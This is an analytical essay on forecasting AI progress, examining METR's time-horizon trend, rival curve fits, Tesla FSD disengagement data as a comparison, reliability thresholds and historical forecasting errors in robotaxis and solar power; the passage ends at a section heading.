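Ge and colleagues published the best-known challenge to the exponential in February 2026. They fitted a single logistic curve, or sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that such a fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow in absolute terms, far in the future. The new fit put it on June 6, 2025, about eight months before their paper.

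The paper does not state the ceiling, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In METR's original estimates, the records on either side of that point were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. Doubling these gives a ceiling between three and four hours.

METR had already published a higher figure in December 2025, when it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes. The 95% interval started at 1 hour and 49 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the curve. Its later estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Some of that increase comes from the revised tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives between five and six hours, still below 8.5 hours, the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview. The curve failed within three months of the paper's publication.

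It had fit the earlier data closely but predicted the later data poorly. The next table gives the errors the paper reports. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. The three "product" curves multiply the quality of the base model by a factor for its trained reasoning.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Product, with sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
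| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Product, with splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Product, with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These errors are in minutes, which puts METR's exponential at a disadvantage, because METR fitted it to logarithms.

The error of 2,875 in the last row is oddly high. If the factor for reasoning is close to zero, the product with exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's, so its best possible error in minutes can't be much worse than 340. The reason must be the fitting method, since Ge and colleagues fitted the product curves to successes and failures on individual tasks and only afterwards calculated the errors in minutes. So the table does not show that sigmoids describe progress better than exponentials, even among the product curves.

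The product with sigmoids makes a forecast that is harder to dismiss. It puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, and it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 before levelling off. But METR's long-run trend of 196 days per doubling gives a horizon of about five hours for July, and Opus 4.6 had more than twice that in February. Both curves were therefore too low before they separated. The November update shows no sign of levelling off, though it came less than five months after the predicted start.

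Ge and colleagues' broader claim is that the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They did not set out to make a rigorous forecast, and this claim still holds even though their curve failed. New measurements can rule out a particular ceiling, as they did with one of four hours, but a ceiling of a thousand hours would not have shown up in any of METR's data so far.

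### Four shapes that fit equally well

Jonas Moss made a stronger argument for the same point that month in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Moss used item response theory and let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which METR's method does not do explicitly. Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially.

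All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out data differed by at most about 6 points, but their forecasts were far apart. The table shows the forecast dates for a model to have a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks of two lengths, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Ability over time | Growth of the horizon | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
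| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Either; the fit is faster | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic predict dates ten months apart for the first milestone and two and a half years apart for the second. An interval from any one curve is misleading because it assumes that the curve has the right shape. For the straight line, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

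The data gave some evidence about the curve's shape. The power law allowed growth either faster or slower than exponential, and the best fit was faster. Moss concluded that the data did not support growth slower than exponential, at least under that formula. The saturating curve fitted as well as the others because its ceiling could lie above everything measured so far.

Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original study, replied that METR had data back to 2019 and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then added the older models. The scores moved even closer together, differing by at most about 3 points, although none of the smooth curves fit a visible kink before mid-2024 well. The longer record therefore did not settle the question, because the extra years may follow a different trend.

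METR gives two further reasons on its dashboard for preferring an exponential. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear curve or a hyperbolic one, which accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. This reason is sound, but it rules out only those two alternatives. METR also calls a logistic curve a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. This is evidence against a nearby ceiling but doesn't rule out a more distant one.

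In a METR note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, Kwa also describes an argument for acceleration that does not depend on the data. The argument is that an AI as generally capable as people would have an infinite time horizon, so growth in the time horizon must at some point become faster than exponential. This is plausible if such an AI is possible, but it does not establish when growth would accelerate. Kwa adds that changing the assumed rate of acceleration can move one well-known forecast of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

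Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a one-hour task of average difficulty, its success rate over all one-hour tasks is lower, because an unusually easy task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while an unusually hard one can lower it by up to 80. Moss thought METR had measured success on tasks of average difficulty.

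Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, so the hard ones already count. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's figures were 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for all tasks. Moss accepted that the description of METR's method had been wrong, but not that METR's figure measured success over all tasks. A statistician who works with METR suggested that Moss's 5-minute figure came partly from tasks with guessed human times, since errors in the guesses make tasks of the same length look more varied than they are.

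Switching between the two definitions moves the dates in Moss's forecasts by 10 to 20 months, but it doesn't change the shape of the curve because it lowers every horizon by roughly the same factor.

### How an uneven scale can bend a trend

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian published their finding about tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, based on results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR had assumed a straight-line relation between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a flexible curve, which is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's line on all 12 of their measures.

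A simplified example shows how this affects a trend. Suppose that each doubling of task length adds one point of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where all four doublings together add only one point. The first AI developer in the table improves its models by one point every six months. The second improves at the same pace until month 6, then at a quarter of that pace.

| Month | Steady ability | Horizon | Slowing ability | Horizon |
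|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 min | 0 | 1 min |
| 6 | 1 | 2 min | 1 | 2 min |
| 12 | 2 | 32 min | 1.25 | 4 min |
| 18 | 3 | 64 min | 1.5 | 8 min |
| 24 | 4 | 128 min | 1.75 | 16 min |

The first developer's horizon grows 16-fold in six months, though its rate of improvement never changes. The second developer's horizon keeps doubling every six months, even though its improvement slows sharply. Over a stretch where difficulty rises steeply, steady progress would look like a plateau.

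In the real data, the frontier crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at about an hour. The flat stretch may therefore have exaggerated growth in those two years. But it can't account for the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, all of which took place above 30 minutes. In less than a year, the horizon rose from one hour to about twelve, a doubling time of 97 days.

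Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. When rescaled to METR's units, these estimates were almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own corrected time horizons were. They suspect that METR's method, by assuming a straight line, averages over the flat stretch and so measures ability instead of time. If so, the trend is a better guide to ability than its label suggests, but a ten-minute horizon does not necessarily mean ten minutes of work.

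Their finding has limits. Moss looked at the same relation and saw little curvature but a lot of scatter. Nobody can tell in advance whether difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks that take people days or weeks. The longer tasks in METR's November update need the same check before anyone treats a change in their trend as a change in AI progress.

### Errors that grow with task length

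Most of the problems in METR's note on modelling assumptions have the largest effect on the newest models, so they can change the doubling time as well as the horizons. The table shows how much each problem could change the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 12-hour estimate |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% lower |
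| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower |
| Noise in the human task times | About 30% lower, with a range of 0 to 60% |
| Capping all task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |

Noise in the task times can inflate a model's horizon. METR found that 80% of its experts' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be ones the experts overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added artificial noise to the task times, observed how the horizon rose and extrapolated back to zero noise. It warns that this extrapolation is very uncertain.

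Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, but changed the horizons of most other models by only 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. The drop came mainly from a few machine learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good, which shows how few tasks now determine a record horizon.

With both adjustments, the standard curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stays at one hour, the doubling time between the two models rises from 97 days to 143. That is still shorter than the long-run 196 days, but most of the apparent speed-up since 2023 disappears. A commenter in the discussion under *METR Time Horizons* raised a similar doubt. The 50% horizon had recently grown much faster than the 80% horizon, although the two used to move together, and the commenter took this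 as a sign that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

A twofold error in the latest horizon distorts the long-run trend much less than the recent one, because it amounts to one doubling out of about 14 since GPT-2 but one out of fewer than four since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is why ErnestScribbler found that different treatments of the human times barely changed the doubling time, even though counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. That analysis could not account for one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the measured one.

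Kwa's note mentions a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so if METR's experts consistently guess too high or too low for them, the acceleration in 2025 could be partly an error. METR could test this by paying people to complete more of the long tasks, though a single attempt at a week-long task takes an expert a week.

### A speed-up on the index, and doubts from daily work

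While METR's task suite was saturated, analysts turned to the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR used this as part of the evidence for its estimate that capabilities at the company were advancing at about twice their earlier rate.

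Because index points correspond to the logarithm of the odds, a rate 1.9 times as high would nearly halve the doubling time of the odds. The time horizon shows no comparable change, having doubled every 89 to 131 days before the speed-up and about every 110 days in the November update. The two results may still be compatible, since the index covers one company and the 110 days may be an average over a period that began before the speed-up.

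An uneven scale could also produce the acceleration. If recent models have reached a range where the benchmarks are too closely spaced in real difficulty, their scores will rise faster without any change in the pace of progress. Outsiders can't check whether this has happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

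The sharpest criticism of both measures comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Analysts had converted index scores into time horizons to extend METR's chart past its ceiling, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1, 2026. Naam compared this figure with results OpenAI and Google had published on their models' performance in the companies' own work. It was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the gaps shrank to 33-fold and 41-fold.

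Part of such a gap can come from tasks that no model could complete, for instance because the instructions are wrong. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible. A model then has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β = 1, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, but 94% of the time only on tasks a sixteenth as long, so the impossible requests cut its measured 80% horizon by a factor of four. If more than 20% of short requests were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

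A factor of four would still leave most of a 33-fold gap. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. A constant gap would not change the shape of the curve, so Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the converted figures did. Four months is too short to establish a different curve, but if OpenAI keeps publishing the figure, it will become the first long series on how reliably language models do real work.

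## Driving and language models on one scale

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, measured driving and language models in the same unit, the time horizon, using nine benchmarks. Most cover work such as software, mathematics, science questions and operating a computer. The driving benchmark is a record of how often drivers have to take over from Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes but needs a driver to watch the road.

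### From miles to minutes

Tesla does not publish its disengagements, so METR used the FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners log their drives. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task, and calculated a 50% horizon for each software version in three steps:

1. Take the average distance between disengagements, weighted so that city and highway miles count equally. METR left out versions with few miles.
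2. Convert the distance into driving time, at 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.
3. Multiply by ln(2), or 0.69. If failures arrive at a constant rate with an average gap of m, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/m), which falls to 50% when t = m·ln(2).

Electrek gives 28 miles per disengagement for version 12.3.6. If half of those miles were in cities, the 14 city miles took 28 minutes and the 14 highway miles took 14. The average time between disengagements is then 42 minutes, and the 50% horizon is 29 minutes.

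Drivers often take over for comfort or courtesy. In the FSD Community Tracker, a disengagement is critical only if it concerns safety, for example when the car is about to run a red light. Version 12.3.6 had one critical disengagement every 181 miles, which converts to a horizon of 3.1 hours. METR counted all disengagements, so its horizons for Tesla are much shorter than a safety measure would give.

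In software, mathematics and science, METR found horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's horizon doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows about 3.5-fold in three years, while one that doubles every 6 months grows 64-fold. METR concluded that progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain it studied.

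The doubling times are easier to compare than the horizons. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, because people could split them up. A long drive is like that series of problems, since the second half-hour is usually no harder than the first. A longer driving horizon therefore means only that the driving system fails less often, while a longer horizon on software tasks usually means that the AI can also do harder work.

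### Too few doublings to show a curve

METR does not state how many Tesla versions its trend line includes, but the record was short. The blogger Roth, who downloaded the tracker's data in 2026, lists 128 miles per critical disengagement for version 10.12.2, 208 for 11.4.4, 209 for 12.6.4 and 395 for 13.2.9, the current version when METR published. The figure tripled from the first of these versions to the last, which is only 1.6 doublings.

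Over such a small range, a straight line and an exponential through the same endpoints never differ by more than 17%. The tracker's 95% range for the 13.2 versions was much wider, at 218 to 670 miles. But after three more periods of the same length, the straight line would reach about 1,200 miles and the exponential about 11,600. METR's statement is therefore correct for Tesla, but it would also be correct for almost any record this short.

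METR also kept only record-setting versions, which hides any setback or plateau.

Volunteers submit the reports, and the site recognises its top contributors every week (Fortune, 2025). The tracker had 40,000 miles for version 13.2.9, while Tesla claimed to have 4.5 billion miles of FSD data that it did not share, according to Electrek. METR warns that people may use the software only where they expect it to work. If this bias stays constant, it raises every figure by the same factor and does not change the doubling time. But if drivers gain confidence and try more difficult roads, progress will seem to slow down.

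Tesla is also probably far behind Waymo, as METR acknowledges, so its record does not represent the frontier of self-driving. METR left Waymo out because Waymo does not publish the necessary data and its claims about interventions are hard to interpret. Including Waymo's disengagement reports to California would have changed the conclusion. At 30 miles per hour, the reported figures convert to a horizon of about 690 hours in 2020 and about 440 in 2025. This decline is clearly slower than exponential growth, although needless takeovers and harder test routes may explain much of it.

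### The apparent collapse of version 14

Tesla began releasing version 14 in October 2025. The table shows Roth's figures for it and earlier versions. The percentages cover testers who had driven at least 50 miles.

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 7.8% | 43.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 6.8% | 26.0% |
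| 13.2 | 444 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

The first reported figures were far below the later peak. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported 732 miles per critical disengagement, based on just over 4,000 miles of driving. That implies about six critical disengagements, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 340 to 2,000 miles. The tracker's figure for version 14.1 later rose above 9,000 miles, and the next version's was less than a fifth of that. *Tesla's FSD safety metrics sharply deteriorating, says analyst* reports that Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research took a similar fall in the city figure, from 4,109 miles to 809, as a sign that safety had collapsed.

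Sparse data can produce such a fall without any change in the software. Suppose the true figure is one critical disengagement every 1,650 miles, and the first testers drive 5,000 miles. On average, they would have about three, but there is a 20% chance that they have one or none. The tracker would then show at least 5,000 miles per critical disengagement, and would drop by at least two-thirds as further reports brought it back to the true value.

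Roth gives this as the main explanation, but chance alone probably can't account for a figure as high as 9,263 miles. Even if that figure rested on a single event, software with a true figure of 1,642 miles would do that well only about 2% of the time. Roth's published code gives a 95% range of 9,138 to 9,388 miles, which can't be right because a range that narrow would require about 20,000 critical disengagements and nearly 200 million miles of driving.

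The choice of testers probably mattered too. Version 14.1 went only to an early-access group, while version 14.2 came with a free trial for about 1.5 million vehicles. To check whether newcomers had lowered the figures, Roth compared all testers with those who had driven at least 50 miles. The share of drives without a critical disengagement differed by no more than half a percentage point for any version, so Roth ruled this explanation out. But critical disengagements are rare enough that half a point is a large difference. Among testers with at least 50 miles, the share of drives with one rose from 0.2% in version 14.1 to 1.1% in version 14.2, more than fivefold. Among all testers, it rose from 0.6% to 1.1%, less than twofold.

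Early figures for other versions were also unreliable. Version 12.5 started at 331 miles per critical disengagement, based on 1,591 miles of driving, but Electrek later put the average across all 12.5 updates at 183 miles. Version 13's highway figure fell from 723 miles to 624 as the data nearly doubled.

Without the 14.1 peak, version 14 still looks like a large improvement in safety. Miles per critical disengagement rose from 395 for version 13.2.9, which Tesla released in May 2025, to 1,750 for version 14.3 about a year later. That is a doubling every five to six months, much faster than METR's 20 months. But nearly all of the gain came in one step, and the ranges for versions 14.2 and 14.3 overlap.

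METR's own measure counts every disengagement. The share of drives with at least one barely improved between versions 13.2 and 14.2, then doubled in version 14.3. Roth blames the doubling on a faulty build, 14.3.2, and reports that the next build was better. The tracker therefore shows either faster progress or almost none since METR's study, depending on which disengagements an analyst counts.

### From 50% to 99.9%

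METR's conversion assumes that a car is as likely to fail in its fiftieth minute as in its first. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same assumption to language models. If an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, its success rate halves with every extra 50% horizon h, like the remaining atoms of a radioactive substance:

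chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

One possible reason is that a long task consists of smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task. An AI with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work then has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is h·ln(p)/ln(0.5). At 99.9%, this is about 1/693 of the 50% horizon, so a 16-hour horizon shrinks to 83 seconds. Each additional nine of reliability makes the horizon ten times shorter. Regaining the original length takes 3.3 doublings, which is about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months and 5.5 years if it doubles every 20 months.

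Ord's model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon. Ord considered this close to the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons were generally a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were about 70 minutes and 12 hours, a ratio of about a tenth. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that noise in the human task times distorts both figures, and that correcting for it raises the ratio to about a sixth, half of what Ord's model predicts.

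Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls over the task. It was below 1 for every AI model (0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones) and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate is probably not constant.

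A failure rate can fall because easy and hard tasks are mixed together, even if the AI does not become more dependable as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have one of 16 hours. The failure rate is constant within each task, but the combined 50% horizon is 3 hours and the 80% horizon is 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, which is close to METR's original result. Ord had already pointed out this effect in the first paper. METR's conversion for Tesla similarly mixes easy and hard roads, so multiplying by ln(2) gives only a rough horizon.

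The next table starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours and applies three curves. The logistic curve is the kind METR uses, and its slope makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 50 seconds |
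| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 19 seconds | 1 second |

The data do not show which of the last two columns is right. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted better for seven language models and the Weibull for another seven. The two curves nearly coincide between success rates of 20% and 80%, where most of the information lies. At 99% they differ by a factor of 5.6 in the table and, according to Ord, by a factor of about 20 when fitted to real models. Hamilton estimates that a direct test at very low failure rates could require 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's suite has 228. The tasks would also need almost perfect grading, because at a 99.9% success rate the failures caused by a few broken tasks would outnumber the AI's own.

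If the success curve keeps its shape as AI models improve, requiring higher reliability delays a milestone but does not change how fast horizons grow. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50%, but the latest figures cast some doubt on this. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.3 months and the 80% horizon every 5.4 months. METR changed its tasks during that period, and the most recent 50% horizons are the least certain, so this gap may not last.

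People can use a language model that succeeds half the time if they check its work, but a car without a driver needs far more reliability. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on FSD, has said that unsupervised driving requires as many miles per critical intervention as humans drive between collisions, which is 700,000 according to Electrek. With version 14.3, a ten-mile trip has a 99.4% chance of avoiding a critical disengagement, but the software still falls short of Elluswamy's standard by a factor of 400. To reach it, the miles between critical disengagements would have to double 8.6 times, which would take about 14 years at METR's rate for Tesla and 4 years at the rate since version 13.2.9. The real gap may be smaller, because many critical disengagements would not have ended in a collision.

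### Why driving may improve more slowly

The required reliability explains why driverless cars took so long to arrive, but not why the horizon takes longer to double. The table lists five possible reasons for the slower doubling, some of which would change the shape of the curve and others mainly how fast it rises.

| Explanation | Effect on speed | Effect on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vehicle hardware | Slower progress between generations of computer | Progress can level off within each generation |
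| Rare events | Each gain needs more miles | Slower than exponential unless total miles grow exponentially |
| Costly real-world data | Slower progress for a given budget | None, unless each useful example keeps getting more expensive |
| Changing routes | None on the software itself | Can flatten or bend the measured curve |
| Benchmarks chosen for easy progress | Other domains look faster than they are | Can hide a slow start and a later plateau |

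An AI company can run a larger language model as soon as it has the chips, but a car keeps the computer it was built with. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's latest software worked only on vehicles with the newer of its two computers. Even so, miles per critical disengagement rose about fourfold from version 13 to version 14 on that same newer computer. Fixed hardware may matter more once the software uses all of the computer's capacity.

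*Rare events.* If engineers remove faults one by one, reliability is a power law in total miles, as derived earlier. Tesla's data allow a rough check. Briefly's *Tesla owners surpass 8 billion miles driven on FSD Supervised* (2026) gives the miles driven each year:

| Year | Miles driven with FSD | Growth in the total since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6 million | – |
| 2022 | 80 million | 14-fold |
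| 2023 | 670 million | 9-fold |
| 2024 | 2.25 billion | 4-fold |
| 2025 | 4.25 billion | 2.4-fold |

Between version 10.12.2 in 2022 and version 14.3 in 2026, miles per critical disengagement rose about 14-fold, while the fleet's total miles rose from between 6 and 86 million to roughly 10 billion. On log-log axes this gives a slope of 0.35 to 0.55, within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that engineers usually find in reliability tests. Because growth in total miles has slowed so much, Tesla's reliability should now be taking longer to double under the power law. Instead, reliability doubled about twice with version 14 while total miles roughly doubled. A better design that handles many situations at once could explain this, but fixing rare faults one at a time could not.

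Real-world driving data is costly to collect. A company can test a language model on thousands of automatically graded tasks in parallel, while a car has to drive to encounter a new situation. This constraint should matter less for Tesla than for its competitors, because Tesla's customers do the driving. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports more than 20 million miles a day. At version 14.3's rate, those miles would include over 11,000 critical disengagements. Finding failures is therefore unlikely to be Tesla's main constraint, though it still has to select, transmit and learn from them. For a company with a few hundred cars, the growing distance between new failures would slow improvement and also make it fall increasingly behind an exponential trend.

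In Roth's figures, miles per critical disengagement vary widely by state, from 80 in Oregon to 345 in California and 2,524 in Texas. A change in where people use the software can therefore easily outweigh a year's progress at METR's rate. A single shift moves the whole curve up or down, while a steady move to harder roads makes exponential progress look slower than exponential. The tracker's totals do not separate the effect of changing routes from changes in the software.

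METR thinks researchers may tend to publish benchmarks in areas where AI is about to improve quickly. Benchmark tasks are also easy to run and score, which makes it easier to train AI on similar ones. Analysts stop using a benchmark once scores approach the maximum, so its record mostly covers the steep middle of an S-curve. Tesla's data are the only data in the study from everyday use, so part of the difference in speed may come from the difference between benchmarks and real work. The slow growth in OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work also suggests this.

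## Forecasts that got the curve wrong

A forecast that a technology will reach some goal by a certain date can fail even if the curve is right. The forecaster also has to know how good the technology is today, how good it must become, how fast it is improving and how long people will take to adopt it once it works. If progress is exponential, the total wait is

doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ current level) + delay before use

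Suppose a driving system fails once every 1,000 miles, and the distance between failures doubles every year. If the system must reach a million miles between failures, that takes ten years, and the company can then start its service immediately. The table shows how much longer the wait would be if the forecaster made one mistake.

| What the forecaster misjudged | Example | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|
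| Starting level | The system really fails every 500 miles | 1 year |
| Required threshold | It needs 8 million miles between failures | 3 years |
| Rate | Each doubling takes 18 months | 5 years |
| Shape | Reliability doubles in a year at today's pace, but grows with the square of the project's age | About 78 years |
| Step from capability to use | Permits and factories take 4 years | 4 years |

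A mistake about the shape of the curve can do the most harm, but an analyst can't tell from a missed date alone which mistake caused it. The analyst also needs to know what the forecaster assumed and what happened between the forecast and the predicted date.

### Robotaxi promises, 2015 to 2019

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Fortune in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. In September 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made a five-year forecast in his essay *The Third Transportation Revolution*. General Motors gave investors a date for Cruise in November 2017, and Waymo announced a large order of Jaguar cars in March 2018. Musk made another forecast at Tesla's Autonomy Day for investors in April 2019.

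| Company and date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Owners still had to supervise their cars ten years later |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Almost none by September 2021 |
| Cruise, 2017 | Large-scale service in dense cities in 2019 | First paid driverless rides in 2022; General Motors ended the service in December 2024 |
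| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a potential million trips a day | Roughly 80,000 to 100,000 trips a day in November 2026 |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A small service from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

None of these predictions included a fitted curve or a doubling time, so there is little basis for blaming them on exponential thinking. The records are enough to roughly diagnose the other errors.

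Musk argued in 2019 that Tesla's cars already had the necessary hardware, so a software update could turn the whole fleet into robotaxis. By the end of 2020 Tesla had sold more than a million such cars, but the software was far from ready. Even the 2022 version had a critical disengagement every 128 miles in the owners' tracker, and Tesla's head of self-driving software later set a standard of 700,000 miles. Closing that gap would take 12.4 doublings, so to do it in a year Tesla would have had to double the software's reliability about once a month. Musk must have badly misjudged the starting level, the threshold or both.

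General Motors came closest to extrapolating a trend. Its president, Dan Ammann, said Cruise would be ready in 2019 if it continued at its current rate of change. Cruise's reports to California suggest that it kept improving quickly, with miles per disengagement doubling about every 10 months from December 2017 to November 2019. But two years at that pace multiplies reliability by only about five, so the plan could work only if Cruise was already within a factor of five of the reliability it needed. In July 2019, Ammann postponed the launch to allow more testing. Disengagements are a poor measure of reliability, but they suggest that GM misjudged how far Cruise had to go, rather than that progress suddenly slowed.

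Waymo's figure described what its cars could do, assuming 50 trips per car per day, and was not a promise. At the midpoint of FutureSearch's estimate for November 2026, Waymo had 4,488 cars, each giving about 20 trips a day. The company had planned for about 4.5 times as many cars and 2.5 times as many trips per car. It opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 but took until May 2024 to reach 50,000 paid rides a week. Much of its error was in how long it would take to go from a car that worked in one suburb to a large service, although the software also had to improve before it could handle San Francisco.

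Lyft's forecast depended even more on that step. The company provided more than 600 million rides in 2018, while Waymo provided 15 million in all of 2025. Even with perfect software by 2021, Lyft would have needed a fleet many times larger than any robotaxi company has built.

### Solar power and the straight line

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power, and in this case the error clearly came from the shape of the curve it assumed. In June 2024, The Economist compared the agency's projections with actual capacity. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, the IEA projected 244 GW for 2030. The world reached that level in 2016 and had 1,419 GW by 2023.

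The pace of installation in 2009 rules out an exponential curve from 23 GW in 2009 to 244 GW in 2030. That curve adds less than 3 GW in its first year, but companies had installed about 7 GW in 2009 alone. A straight line between the same points adds 10.5 GW every year, which is much closer to the pace at the time. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, has compared successive editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* with actual installations. Each new edition started from a higher level and projected roughly flat yearly additions, while the actual additions kept rising.

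The next table extends two curves from 2009 to 2023. The exponential uses the average pace from 2009 to 2016, which nobody could have known in 2009.

| Curve | Capacity in 2023 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line towards the IEA's 2030 figure | 170 GW | 8 times too low |
| Exponential at the 2009–2016 pace | about 4,000 GW | Almost 3 times too high |
| Actual | 1,419 GW | – |

The exponential is also wrong, because solar capacity doubled about every two years until 2016 and about every three years after that, but the straight line is much further off. Also in 2009, Greenpeace projected 921 GW for 2030. That implies a doubling time of about four years, which is much faster growth than the IEA projected but still too slow.

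The IEA presents its figures as scenarios that depend on government policy, not as forecasts. New subsidies can explain why a single edition was too low, but they explain a decade of errors in the same direction less well. According to the energy analyst Nat Bullard, cited in The Economist, installations over most of the 2010s typically exceeded the IEA's five-year figures by 235%. A straight-line projection also leaves out the feedback between production and price.

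### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

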